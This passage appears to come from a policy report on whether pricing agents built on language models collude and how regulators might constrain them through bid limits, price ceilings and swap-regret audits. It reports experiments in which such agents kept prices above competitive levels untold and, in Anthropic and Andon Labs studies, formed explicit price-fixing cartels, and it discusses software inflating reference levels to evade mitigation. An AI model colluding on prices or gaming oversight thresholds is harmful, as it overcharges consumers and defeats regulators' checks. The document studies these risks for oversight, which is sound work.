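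The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the benchmark to the price that maximises joint profit. In 2024 they had also found that the wording of instructions affected earnings in first-price auctions. GPT-4 agents earned about 12 per cent of the item's value per auction when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but less than 1 per cent when reminded that higher bids win more often.

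To test whether these agents were avoiding retaliation, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents' notes therefore influence their prices, although 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the benchmark and the joint-profit price.

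The evidence that the agents retaliate is weaker. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first set of instructions cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller in this market that always charged its best reply to the rival's last price would cut by about 4 cents without intending to punish anyone.

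The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. In one set-up, Bichler and colleagues gave agents the full price history, including rivals' prices, and asked for a new price every period. Prices stayed high even with identical products, and buyers kept only 15 per cent of the available surplus. In another, agents saw a summary of their own results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods. Buyers then kept 95 per cent. The researchers also changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Either hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved how far prices rose above the benchmark. Asking for a mix of prices instead of a single price made almost no difference.

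### Markets with several models

Rival firms may well use models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers that could not communicate in a market with a benchmark price of 1.33 and a joint-profit price of 2.05. Each seller ran on Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. The profit measure is again 0 at the benchmark and 1 at the joint maximum.

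| Sellers | Average price | Profit measure | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
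| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers made less than the benchmark profit because in most runs their prices drifted so far above the joint-profit level that many buyers bought nothing. An authority that looked only at profits would have mistaken this overpricing for competition.

Gemini and Claude sellers reached high prices by starting high, cutting for about 30 periods, and then mostly leaving their prices alone. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, far above the joint-profit level, and each seller earned less than half the benchmark profit. When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Undercutting would often have been very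 profitable. For example, a seller whose three rivals charged the joint-profit price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting to 1.50.

Mixing models did not reliably make markets more competitive. The profit measure was higher than the average of the matching single-model markets when Gemini was combined with Claude or DeepSeek, and lower when all four models competed. These comparisons rest on 20 runs each, and none remained significant on Lee's main test after he corrected for making seven comparisons. *Institutional AI* (2026), which mainly tests sanctions on such agents, also reports that pairs using models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs using the same model. Differences in patience may matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which such differences undermine high prices because the less patient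 seller has more to gain from undercutting.

In Lee's mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices up did not profit the most. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and DeepSeek earned considerably more. A fine for leading prices upwards would therefore fall on the firm that gained less. But at those average prices, a DeepSeek seller could have earned roughly 30 per cent more in the current period by cutting its price to about 1.50, and a Gemini seller about 50 per cent more. A best-choice rule would therefore apply to both, and the regulator would not have to decide which one led.

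Agents can also avoid competing on price. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two GPT sellers could each supply two products. Without exchanging messages, each seller withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Some recent experiments let agents communicate, which changes the legal question because courts already look for messages in which competitors agree on prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight Claude agents with identical wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

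After Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't establish it, because sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price when they compete. Anthropic does not say how far the prices were above the competitive level.

### Evidence from real markets

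The best field evidence concerns older pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the study counted a station as an adopter when several sudden changes in its pricing coincided, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations might also have adopted the software when their margins were about to rise anyway. To allow for this, the study used adoption decisions across a station's whole brand, which depend less on conditions in one local market.

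Stations without a local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. Better demand prediction would have helped a lone station too, so the increase more likely came from a change in how the stations interacted. The researchers could not observe the programs, so the study does not show whether the programs retaliated against price cuts or failed to learn that cuts would be profitable.

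Other field studies are suggestive. Musolff (2022) found that repricing programs on Amazon undercut one another for a while and then reset to a high price, which weakened competition. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could the firms getting better at judging what customers would pay.

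None of these studies measures what happens when language models set prices in a real market, although Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. The laboratory markets are much simpler than real ones. Their sellers usually have constant costs and face the same demand every period, no new seller can enter, and no manager is there to notice that a price of 3.00 is losing customers. The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without being told to, but not how often this happens in practice.

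### Consequences for a rule

High prices can arise in several ways, so a rule designed for one may miss the others. A ban on punishing rivals would have little effect on Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers, which did not respond to about four in five late undercuts. It would also not cover Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, whose programs contain no punishment.

The effects of rules on information are even harder to predict. Hiding rivals' prices made Bichler and colleagues' agents more competitive when both used the same set-up. But when they hid the rival's price from only one of two agents, that agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable and followed its rival to higher prices. Prices in that single run averaged 0.26 in the final periods, compared with competitive prices of about 0.13 or less. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, by contrast, telling bidders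 more about the competition ended the low bids.

Approving particular models would not solve the problem, because the same model can be competitive under one set of instructions and collusive under another. The result may also depend on which models rivals use. DeepSeek sellers averaged 1.51 among themselves and 1.79 alongside Gemini, so a firm's prices could rise after a competitor switched to another supplier's model, even if the firm left its own software unchanged.

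Limits on price levels and best-choice rules depend less on how high prices arise, because they apply to the resulting prices. But if two sellers divide the products between them, as Lin and colleagues' agents did, each may be charging its most profitable price for a product that nobody else offers, and a best-choice rule would allow that price. A limit on the price level could still lower it, provided the authority knew enough about costs and demand to set the limit.

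## Can a regulator set limits on prices or bids directly?

Operators of wholesale electricity markets already limit what sellers may bid, without investigating whether the sellers colluded. Power plants bid to supply electricity hour by hour. The operator, which also runs the grid, accepts the cheapest bids until supply meets demand, and every accepted plant at a given location receives the same price. Buyers barely reduce their use when the price jumps, so a company whose plants the grid cannot do without could charge almost anything. New York's operator, NYISO, introduced automatic limits in 1999. Others followed after the California crisis of 2000, when manipulation raised prices by as much as 500 per cent. Six American operators now use them, according to *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025).

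### How an operator replaces a bid

The IESO, which runs Ontario's grid, launched a redesigned market in May 2025 that builds limits on prices or bids into the auction. The IESO applies them in four steps.

1. It looks for conditions that would let a seller raise prices, such as a congested power line that keeps cheaper electricity out of an area.
2. Where it finds them, it compares each bid with a reference level, its estimate of what the plant would bid under competition. A bid may exceed the reference level by a set margin, and the resulting limit is the conduct threshold.
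3. If a bid is above the conduct threshold, the operator calculates market prices again with the reference level in place of the bid. This is the price-impact test.
4. If the original bid raises prices by more than a second threshold, the operator replaces it with the reference level and works out schedules and payments from the revised bids.

Bids are replaced before buyers pay anything. A bid that fails both tests is cut to the reference level, not just to the conduct threshold, so a seller that bids too high loses the whole margin it could have kept. Fusar Bassini and colleagues call this price-cap-and-penalty regulation.

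A seller could evade a limit on bids by leaving a plant out of the auction. The IESO cannot replace a bid that nobody made, so it checks for withheld supply afterwards. It examines whether the company offered less than it would have under competition, and whether prices would have been lower with the missing supply. If both are true and the company has no acceptable explanation, it must pay a charge.

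If a company's technical data for its plant fall outside the permitted range, the IESO rejects the submission without testing its effect on prices. The IESO (2026) plans to treat batteries the same way, with ranges for their minimum and maximum charge and for the share of stored energy they can return. The owner may resubmit, but its software cannot trade on figures outside the range.

### One bid in New England

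The thresholds of ISO New England (ISO-NE), which covers six states, show how much room such a rule can leave. Its scarcity check calculates the residual supply index of each company:

(total supply − the company's supply) ÷ (demand + reserves)

Suppose all plants together can supply 20,000 megawatts, one company owns 3,000 of them, and demand plus reserves comes to 17,500. The index is 17,000 ÷ 17,500, or 0.97. Because it is below 1, the grid cannot meet demand plus reserves without this company, so the operator screens its bids. One of the company's gas plants has a reference level of $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and bids $150.

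| Step | Rule | Result for this bid |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity check | Screen the company if its index is below 1 | 0.97, so the operator screens the bid |
| Conduct threshold | At most $100 or 300% above the reference level, whichever is lower | The limit is $120, and the bid exceeds it |
| Price-impact test | May raise the market price by at most $100 or 200%, whichever is lower | The price is $150 with the bid and $45 without it. The increase of $105 exceeds the limit of $90 |
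| Replacement | Use the reference level | The bid becomes $30, and the plant receives the market price of $45 |

If the market price without the bid had been $70, the bid would have raised it by only $80 and the operator would have left the bid unchanged. A bid of $119 would have passed the conduct test regardless of its effect on the market price, so the plant may bid almost four times its estimated competitive bid.

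Margins like these would permit nearly all the high prices in the laboratory studies. The joint-profit price in the market of Calvano and colleagues is 31 per cent above the benchmark. Even the price of 3.00 that Lee's Gemini sellers charged was only about 126 per cent above that market's benchmark of 1.33.

New York has a stricter formula for areas that are often congested. The margin above the reference level is 2 per cent of the area's average price, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and divided by the number of congested hours. Fusar Bassini and colleagues calculate a margin of $35.58 for the Capital area, which had 187 congested hours and an average price of $37.98 in 2018. If bids pushed the price up by the full margin in every congested hour, the average price for the year would rise by 2 per cent. With ten times as many congested hours, the margin would shrink to about $3.56.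 The formula therefore limits the total yearly overcharge, so it restrains small, persistent markups better than a fixed $100 allowance does. Outside these areas, NYISO's tariff sets the same conduct threshold as New England's and exempts bids below $25.

### Estimating the reference level

An operator can base a reference level on the plant's costs, past market prices or the plant's own accepted bids. A gas plant's costs are fairly easy to estimate because most of the cost of another megawatt-hour is fuel. Using past bids requires less information, but they show how the plant usually bids, which may not be how it would bid under competition.

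A seller can exploit this. If the $30 plant bids $60 for three months and the operator accepts those bids, a reference level based on them rises to $60 and the conduct threshold rises from $120 to $160, so the $150 bid would pass. One plant would struggle to do this alone, since the operator would often reject its $60 bids in favour of cheaper rivals, and rejected bids do not count. But if several learning programs had settled on high bids, the operator would have to accept some of them, and the reference levels would gradually rise with market prices. Fusar Bassini and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments in which human sellers manipulated the limits, for instance by inflating their reference levels.

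A limit set too low can force a plant to sell below cost. Adelowo and Bohland, whose work Fusar Bassini and colleagues summarise, simulated bid limits in the Spanish and Portuguese market. Producers still made a surplus under the limits, and more precise reference levels could increase it, so accuracy benefits sellers as well as buyers. American operators let companies contest the replacement of a bid, for example by showing that they paid more than usual for fuel.

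Batteries are harder to assess because they burn no fuel. The cost of selling stored energy now is mainly the revenue the battery could have earned by selling it later, which depends on future prices. If the battery's operator expects rivals' software to keep those prices high, the cost of selling now rises, and a reference level based on that cost will include part of the price increase the regulator is trying to detect.

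### Do sellers bid lower when the limit applies?

New England's operator reported no replacements under these rules in 2019. The limits might have deterred high bids, or they might have been too loose to matter. To find out, Fusar Bassini and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares bids on either side of the cutoff at which screening begins. Companies with indexes of 0.99 and 1.01 have almost the same power over prices, but the operator checks only the first company's bids against the conduct threshold. A sudden drop in bids at the cutoff would suggest that the threshold deters high bids. For New York, the study used a cutoff based on the cost of congestion.

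In 2019, bids fell by roughly $1 to $2 per MWh at the cutoff, in markets where the average price was about $30, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. In New England, 26 of the 74 companies analysed changed their bids significantly, with a median cut of about $4.40. These tended to be large companies. The operator does not tell companies when it will screen them, and large companies may be better at predicting it.

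The New York results are weaker. Only 17 of 75 bidders changed their bids significantly. The median change was a cut of about $8.60, but roughly a quarter of the 17 raised their bids by at least that much. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 75 tests. The public data also omit the plants' locations, so the researchers had to measure congestion across the whole market, although the operator measures it area by area.

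Fusar Bassini and colleagues then simulated New England's 2019 market under tighter rules. Under the existing rules, at least one company was indispensable in 16 per cent of hours, and bids failed the conduct test in about 10 per cent. No bid affected the price enough to be replaced.

| Change to the rules | Hours with replaced bids | Average price fall in those hours | Gain to buyers over the year |
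|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | none |
| Price-impact threshold cut to $50 or 150% | 5 | $23 per MWh | $1.7 million |
| Conduct threshold cut to $50 or 150% | 15 | $39 per MWh | $9.6 million |
| No scarcity check | 32 | $65 per MWh | $31.4 million |

All the replacements came in November and December, when an unusually large share of plants was unavailable. Even the strictest version lowered the year's average price by less than 1 per cent, from $31.35 to $31.07. The gains are also uncertain because the simulation keeps every 2019 bid unchanged, whereas companies would have adapted to new rules. They might have bid just below the lower thresholds, which would help buyers in more hours, or found ways to raise their reference levels.

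The scarcity check has a weakness where software agents interact, because it considers one company at a time. Three companies might each be dispensable and still keep prices high if their programs all bid high. New England's index would stay above 1 for each company, so the operator would not compare their bids with the reference levels. New York's congestion check does not have this gap, because it covers every plant in a congested area.

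### Bid limits and bidding software

As in the pricing experiments, the cause of high bids can be hard to establish. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four simulated generators to bid in 18 versions of a small electricity market. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when power lines were congested. In three of the congested markets, the researchers forced one generator to bid for immediate profit. In two of these, the other generators temporarily lowered their bids and then returned to their earlier strategies, which looks like punishment. In the third they did not, so the high prices there more plausibly came from the layout of the grid.

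The researchers then retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. The apparent punishment disappeared, but bids did not systematically fall. A ban on retaliation might have ended the retaliation in these markets but left prices about as high. A bid limit would have applied in all three markets, although the operator would still have needed a reference level that the programs could not inflate.

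Overcharges in real markets may be smaller but more persistent, and current thresholds would miss them. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries in Australia. Many owners leave their bidding to software from an outside supplier, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose supplier is known. Eschenbaum asked whether a battery's bids reflect the profits of other owners' batteries that use the same software.

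His test starts with battery capacity that was priced too high to sell. He lowers the bid in a copy of the market, recalculates all prices and checks whether the battery's owner would have earned more. If so, the owner's profit alone does not explain the original bid. He then estimates how much weight the battery's bids seem to give to the profits of rivals that use the same software. A weight of 0 means those profits don't count, and 1 means they count as much as the owner's.

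The estimate was close to 1 during evening peaks when one supplier's software ran about 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. He found no such effect below 30 per cent. He formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software but similar size, and none explained the bids as well. The test does not show how the software produces this result, or whether anyone intended it.

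A typical battery's restraint raised the price by $1.28 per MWh, and the average increase was $2.70. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year. A $100 conduct threshold would not affect markups this small. An operator could at least calculate the scarcity index for each software supplier as well as for each owner, since a check based on ownership treats these batteries as independent competitors.

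### Why other markets are harder

Electricity operators can enforce bid limits because every bid passes through one auction before it takes effect. The operator can rerun the auction without a suspicious bid to see how much the bid mattered. It also helps that sellers offer the same product at a given place and hour, and that engineers know roughly how much fuel each type of plant needs. A company whose bid the operator replaces must still supply power, which answers part of MacKay and Weinstein's worry that price controls cause shortages. New England also has a separate procedure that lets prices rise when supply really is short. Both New England and New York pay plants for being available, which helps owners recover construction costs.

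Most of these conditions fail in retail. A supermarket sells thousands of products that share staff and a building, so there is no obvious way to assign staff and building costs to a carton of milk. Supermarkets don't compete through an auction, and an authority would have to estimate demand to work out the effect of a different price. A shop can also respond to a price limit by dropping the product or lowering its quality.

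In rental housing, flats differ, and a landlord's cost of signing a lease today includes giving up the chance of a better offer next month. If pricing software keeps rents high across a city, a better offer becomes more likely, which makes high rents look justified. The landlord can also leave the flat empty.

Online marketplaces come closer to electricity markets, because the platform sees every offer on its site and could hide one before a customer sees it. But it does not know what sellers paid for their goods, and buyers and sellers can trade elsewhere. If the platform earns a percentage of each sale, it may also have little reason to press for lower prices.

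How well a limit works also depends on the size of the overcharge. Electricity prices can rise many times over during a shortage, so a generous limit can still catch the worst bids. In the two-seller example at the start, the joint-profit prices are only about 20 per cent above the benchmark. An authority whose benchmark estimates might be 20 per cent too low would have to allow prices 25 per cent above them to avoid penalising competitive sellers. If its estimates were correct, the limit for seller 1 would be 0.625, and the joint-profit price of 0.60 would be lawful. Uncertainty about costs causes a similar problem for audits of a firm's own pricing record.

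### Can a ceiling raise prices?

A common objection to published limits is that sellers will treat the maximum as the normal price. A simple model helps to show when this could happen. Suppose n sellers offer identical products at the same constant cost, and customers buy from the cheapest. If all charge a price p, they share a total profit Π(p), so each earns Π(p)/n per period. A seller that undercuts slightly takes almost all of Π(p) for one period and then earns nothing, because its rivals cut their prices to cost. With δ again as the weight on next period's profit, staying at p pays if

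Π(p)/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π(p), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The patience threshold for collusion rises from 0.5 for two sellers to 0.9 for ten, but it does not depend on the price. Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to 10 for a product that costs 4 to make. At a price of 10, two colluding sellers earn 300 each per period, and either could earn almost 600 in a single period by undercutting the other. A price ceiling of 7 halves both figures, to 150 and almost 300, so the sellers need as much patience as before.

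When products differ, the patience required to sustain a price can vary with that price. In the earlier two-seller example, sustaining the joint-profit prices requires a δ of about 0.6, while sustaining prices of 0.55 and 0.60 requires about 0.25. But the sellers could have charged those lower prices without a ceiling. A ceiling above the benchmark removes the highest collusive prices and adds no new ones, because undercutting and punishment both involve lower prices, which remain lawful.

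A price ceiling can therefore raise prices only by helping sellers settle on one of the many prices they could already sustain. If sellers would otherwise have competed, the ceiling may give them a focal point, which is an option people choose because it stands out. If they would have charged the price that maximises their joint profit anyway, a ceiling below that price helps buyers. Bruttel found in experiments with two sellers that collusion is less likely when it requires more patience. A ceiling does not discourage collusion in this way when products are identical, because the required patience stays the same.

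### Evidence from credit cards and laboratories

Most American credit card issuers in the 1980s faced a maximum interest rate set by state law. Knittel and Stango (2001), in *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, found that well over half of the issuers in their sample charged exactly the maximum. This alone is weak evidence of collusion, because an issuer with high costs will charge the maximum even under competition. They therefore used a statistical model to try to separate issuers that the ceiling constrained from issuers that could have charged less, and found a significant share of the latter at the ceiling. This behaviour was more likely in states with few issuers and less likely where the ceiling was high.

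The published version, Knittel and Stango (2003), concludes that tacit collusion at the ceilings was widespread in the early 1980s and weakened as issuers began to compete nationally. But according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, card rates stayed near 18 per cent until 1992, even though the banks' own borrowing costs varied widely, so something besides state ceilings may have kept rates steady.

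Evidence from food prices is consistent with the credit card study. ZEW's *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* describes the repeal of maximum markups on nearly all fresh fruit and vegetables. After the repeal, retail and wholesale prices both fell relative to those of five products that had never had a limit. Wholesalers may have used the maximum as a focal point. A percentage limit can also raise prices because a shop may earn more per item when it pays its supplier more. A study quoted in Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* also linked petrol price ceilings in eastern Canada to higher prices, but could not confirm collusion.

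Laboratory experiments have not reproduced the effect. *Price ceilings as focal points?* (2009) tested it with people acting as sellers and rejected it. Engelmann and Müller suspected that earlier experiments had made collusion too difficult, so for *Collusion through price ceilings?* (2011) they designed markets in which a ceiling should have been most likely to encourage it. Collusion was as rare with a ceiling as without one, and prices were close to the competitive prediction. Engelmann and Müller suggest that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies.

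The experiments make it less likely that ceilings raise prices in general, but they do not rule it out for credit cards, where the same banks faced the same ceiling for years. They also leave open whether ceilings raise prices set by software. For a Q-learning program, the legal maximum is only a limit on what it can charge. But a language model that reads the maximum in its instructions might treat it as a suggested price, since the wording of instructions is known to affect the prices such agents set.

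The possible harm also depends on how tight the ceiling is. If it is 5 per cent above the benchmark, sellers who all raise their prices to it overcharge by 5 per cent. A ceiling at twice the benchmark could do far more harm, although Knittel and Stango's results suggest that sellers are less likely to converge on a high ceiling. A ceiling below the competitive price can instead discourage new sellers. In the credit card data, fewer new issuers entered where the ceiling was binding.

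### When the authority publishes prices

To enforce any price limit, a regulator must collect prices, and publishing them can help sellers coordinate. This happened in Denmark's market for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had public list prices but gave secret discounts, often of a quarter or more. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual plants actually charged, hoping builders would shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices instead rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

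The change was clearest around the Danish city of Aarhus, where four plants served most of the market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April 1994, when the first figures appeared, and July. The plants' prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around their average, but by the end of the period they were within about 2 to 4 per cent of it. The largest discounts disappeared. In Copenhagen, where the authority published prices for only half the plants, the increases were much smaller.

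Costs do not explain the rise, since cement became cheaper and wages hardly moved. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41 per cent of their capacity. Albaek and colleagues conclude that publication let each producer see when a rival gave a discount, which made discounts less worthwhile. They had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions without publication, so they could not measure how prices would have moved without it. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

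Publishing data can also be useful. In July 2025 Australia began releasing data on how much energy its batteries held. Eschenbaum found that batteries then responded better to scarcity, bidding higher when stored energy was scarce and lower when it was plentiful, which helps save energy for when it is needed most. But bids from batteries with the same software also moved together more closely.

American electricity operators avoid part of this problem by keeping reference levels confidential. Each company knows the levels for its own plants, and the published bid data do not name the plants. Rivals therefore have no common maximum to converge on, even though the percentage margins are public. This depends on the operator calculating a separate limit for each registered plant. An authority that set one ceiling for every shop or landlord would have to publish it, which would give them all a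 common maximum.

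## Can a firm's own pricing record show that it competed?

A best-choice rule compares each firm's prices with its best replies to its rivals, so it requires neither an estimate of competitive prices nor a published maximum. Hartline and colleagues have developed this idea into an audit of the data a single firm collects while it sells.

### Regret and swap regret

Suppose a firm with unit cost c has sold for T rounds and charged the price pₜ in round t. Write xₜ(q) for the share of buyers who would have bought from it in that round at the price q, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Its profit would then have been uₜ(q) = (q − c) × xₜ(q). The firm's regret compares its actual profit with the best single price:

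regret = the highest value, over all prices q, of the average of uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)

The average runs over all T rounds. At the joint-profit prices in the two-seller example, seller 1's regret is about 0.006 per buyer, which is what it would gain by charging 0.52 instead of 0.60. Seller 2's regret is about 0.009.

Swap regret compares the firm's profit with a replacement rule σ, such as "whenever I charged 0.60, I should have charged 0.52":

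swap regret = the highest value, over all rules σ, of the average of uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)

Calculating swap regret means finding the best replacement price for all the rounds in which the firm charged a particular price, then repeating this for every price the firm used. Replacing every price with the same one is also a replacement rule, so swap regret is never lower than regret. The two are equal for a firm that always charges the same price.

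Regret and swap regret can differ when a firm knows more about some buyers than others. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 1 can recognise buyers who value neither product above 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. No single price would have earned it more than 0.177, so it has no regret, although it charges most buyers far more than the benchmark. But if it had charged 0.60 instead of 0.66 and kept the 0.30 price, it would have earned about 0.191. Its swap regret is therefore at least 0.013.

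### What happens when every seller has low swap regret

A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint prices in which no firm, seeing only its own price, would gain by changing it. Economists often describe it with an imaginary mediator, who draws a price for each firm from a known joint distribution and tells each firm only its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every firm, every price p it might receive and every alternative q,

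average profit from charging p, given that the firm received p ≥ average profit from charging q, given that the firm received p.

Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, and Hartline gives a short proof. Suppose every firm's swap regret is zero, and we pick one past round at random and tell each firm only what it charged in that round. A firm told 0.60 knows only that the round was one in which it charged 0.60. Its expected gain from switching to 0.52 is the average gain over those rounds, which cannot be positive because its swap regret is zero. The same holds for every firm and every pair of prices, so the record of past prices is a correlated equilibrium. If the firms' swap regrets shrink toward zero, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

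That set is the permitted region under this rule. Fear of retaliation cannot justify a high price inside it, because the comparison counts only the profit from that round. In the two-seller example, with prices in steps of 0.05, the most profitable correlated equilibrium is the competitive benchmark of 0.50 and 0.55. Other markets may have several correlated equilibria. Prices do not have to settle, since a repeating cycle can satisfy the condition.

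Firms' prices can move together and still be inside the permitted region. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. A rule against correlated prices would forbid this. A rule based on swap regret allows it, but a hotel that charges a separate weekday price must choose that price well for weekdays.

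### Why ordinary regret is too weak

Ordinary regret is an easier standard, and many common learning algorithms meet it. But it allows high prices, even when no seller has special information about buyers. Hartline and colleagues proved this in 2025 with a market in which demand never changes. Seller 2 uses a common kind of learning algorithm that favours whichever price would have earned the most in total so far. Seller 1 can lead Seller 2 to charge prices above the benchmark in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet their ordinary regret approaches zero.

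Algorithms of this kind adapt slowly when the market changes, because they give old profits as much weight as new ones. Swap regret reveals the problem because it is calculated separately for the rounds in which a firm charged each price. At least one of the two sellers would fail a swap-regret test, since two sellers with no swap regret cannot both earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium.

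### A test that each firm can pass alone

A limit on swap regret meets Hartline's condition that each firm can comply alone, because a firm can use algorithms that reduce its swap regret towards zero whatever prices its rivals set. These algorithms need only the firm's own prices and sales. A limit on the average market price would not meet the condition, because rivals' decisions could put a firm in breach.

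Hartline describes one such method, which runs a separate learner for each possible price. The program picks a learner at random, and that learner chooses the price to charge. The program sets the probabilities so that it picks the learner for 0.60 exactly as often as it charges 0.60. Each learner then works out what the program should have charged instead of that learner's price, which is the comparison used to measure swap regret.

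The audit uses prices and sales from real trading. This avoids inspecting source code, which could expose trade secrets, and running the program on invented data, which covers only a few of the situations the program will meet. A product can also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

The test therefore judges what happened in the market, not the program itself. A firm that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the coin lands on the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues accept this result and show that market data alone is not enough to judge what the program might have done.

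### How the audit works

The original version has four steps.

1. In every round, the firm's software records the price it charged, its sales and the probability it had given to each possible price.
2. The auditor estimates what the firm would have sold at the prices it did not charge.
3. The auditor calculates the firm's swap regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result.
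4. The auditor adds a margin of error. The firm passes if the total is at most twice a target level, and fails otherwise.

The second step works because learning programs choose some of their prices at random. Suppose a program charges 0.50 with probability 0.02. Whenever a buyer accepts that price, the auditor counts 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 sales, and in every other round the auditor counts none. If 40 per cent of buyers would accept 0.50, 1,000 rounds will include about 20 at that price and about 8 sales. The auditor counts these as 400, the number expected if the program had charged 0.50 in every round. The estimate is right on average, but one extra sale raises it by 50, so it is unreliable for prices the firm rarely charges.

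In the third step, the firm gets the benefit of the doubt about its costs. In the fourth, it bears the burden of proof, because a firm with too little data has a large margin of error and fails the audit even if it competed. The auditor also has to know that the software drew its prices with the recorded probabilities. Hartline and colleagues think firms could prove this with existing cryptography.

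### How much data the audit needs

According to Hartline, the number of rounds that is enough for a reliable result is of the order of

(k × p / (a × r))² × log(k/d)

Here k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest of them, a is the lowest probability with which the program charges any price, r is the target regret and d is the chance of error. With enough data, the test has a probability of at least 1 − d of passing a firm whose regret is at most r, and the same is true of failing a firm whose regret exceeds 2r even at the most favourable plausible cost. A firm in between may pass or fail.

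With ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 0.01, a target regret of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the expression in the first bracket is 20,000. Its square is 400 million and the logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, which gives about 2.1 billion rounds. The original paper's full formula includes constants that raise this to about 6.8 billion. A German petrol station that changed its price 18 times a day would need about a million years to collect that much data, and a website that drew a new price for each of a million customers a day would need almost 19 years.

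These figures are upper bounds on the data needed. They guarantee a reliable result even when demand changes in the worst possible way, and less data might be enough in a market with steadier demand. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales, and leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

The target of 0.05 is also far too loose for the two-seller example. With that target, a firm is guaranteed to fail the audit only if its regret is 0.10 or more, and seller 1's regret at the joint-profit prices is 0.006. To catch seller 1 reliably, the auditor would have to lower the target to about 0.003, which would raise the full requirement to about 1.9 trillion rounds.

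Charging random prices to generate data also creates regret. Suppose seller 1 competes, but charges each price from 0.10 to 1.00, in steps of 0.10, at least 1 per cent of the time. It then loses about 0.007 per buyer, which is more than its regret at the joint-profit prices. The stricter audit could therefore fail the seller for collecting the data that the audit requires. If the seller charged random prices a tenth as often, its loss would be small enough to pass, but the audit would need about a hundred times as much data.

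Regret measures what the seller could gain by competing, not what buyers lose when it doesn't. In this example, the joint-profit prices cost buyers about 0.070 each, more than ten times seller 1's regret. An audit therefore has to detect a very small lost profit to prevent a much larger overcharge.

### Prices the firm never charged

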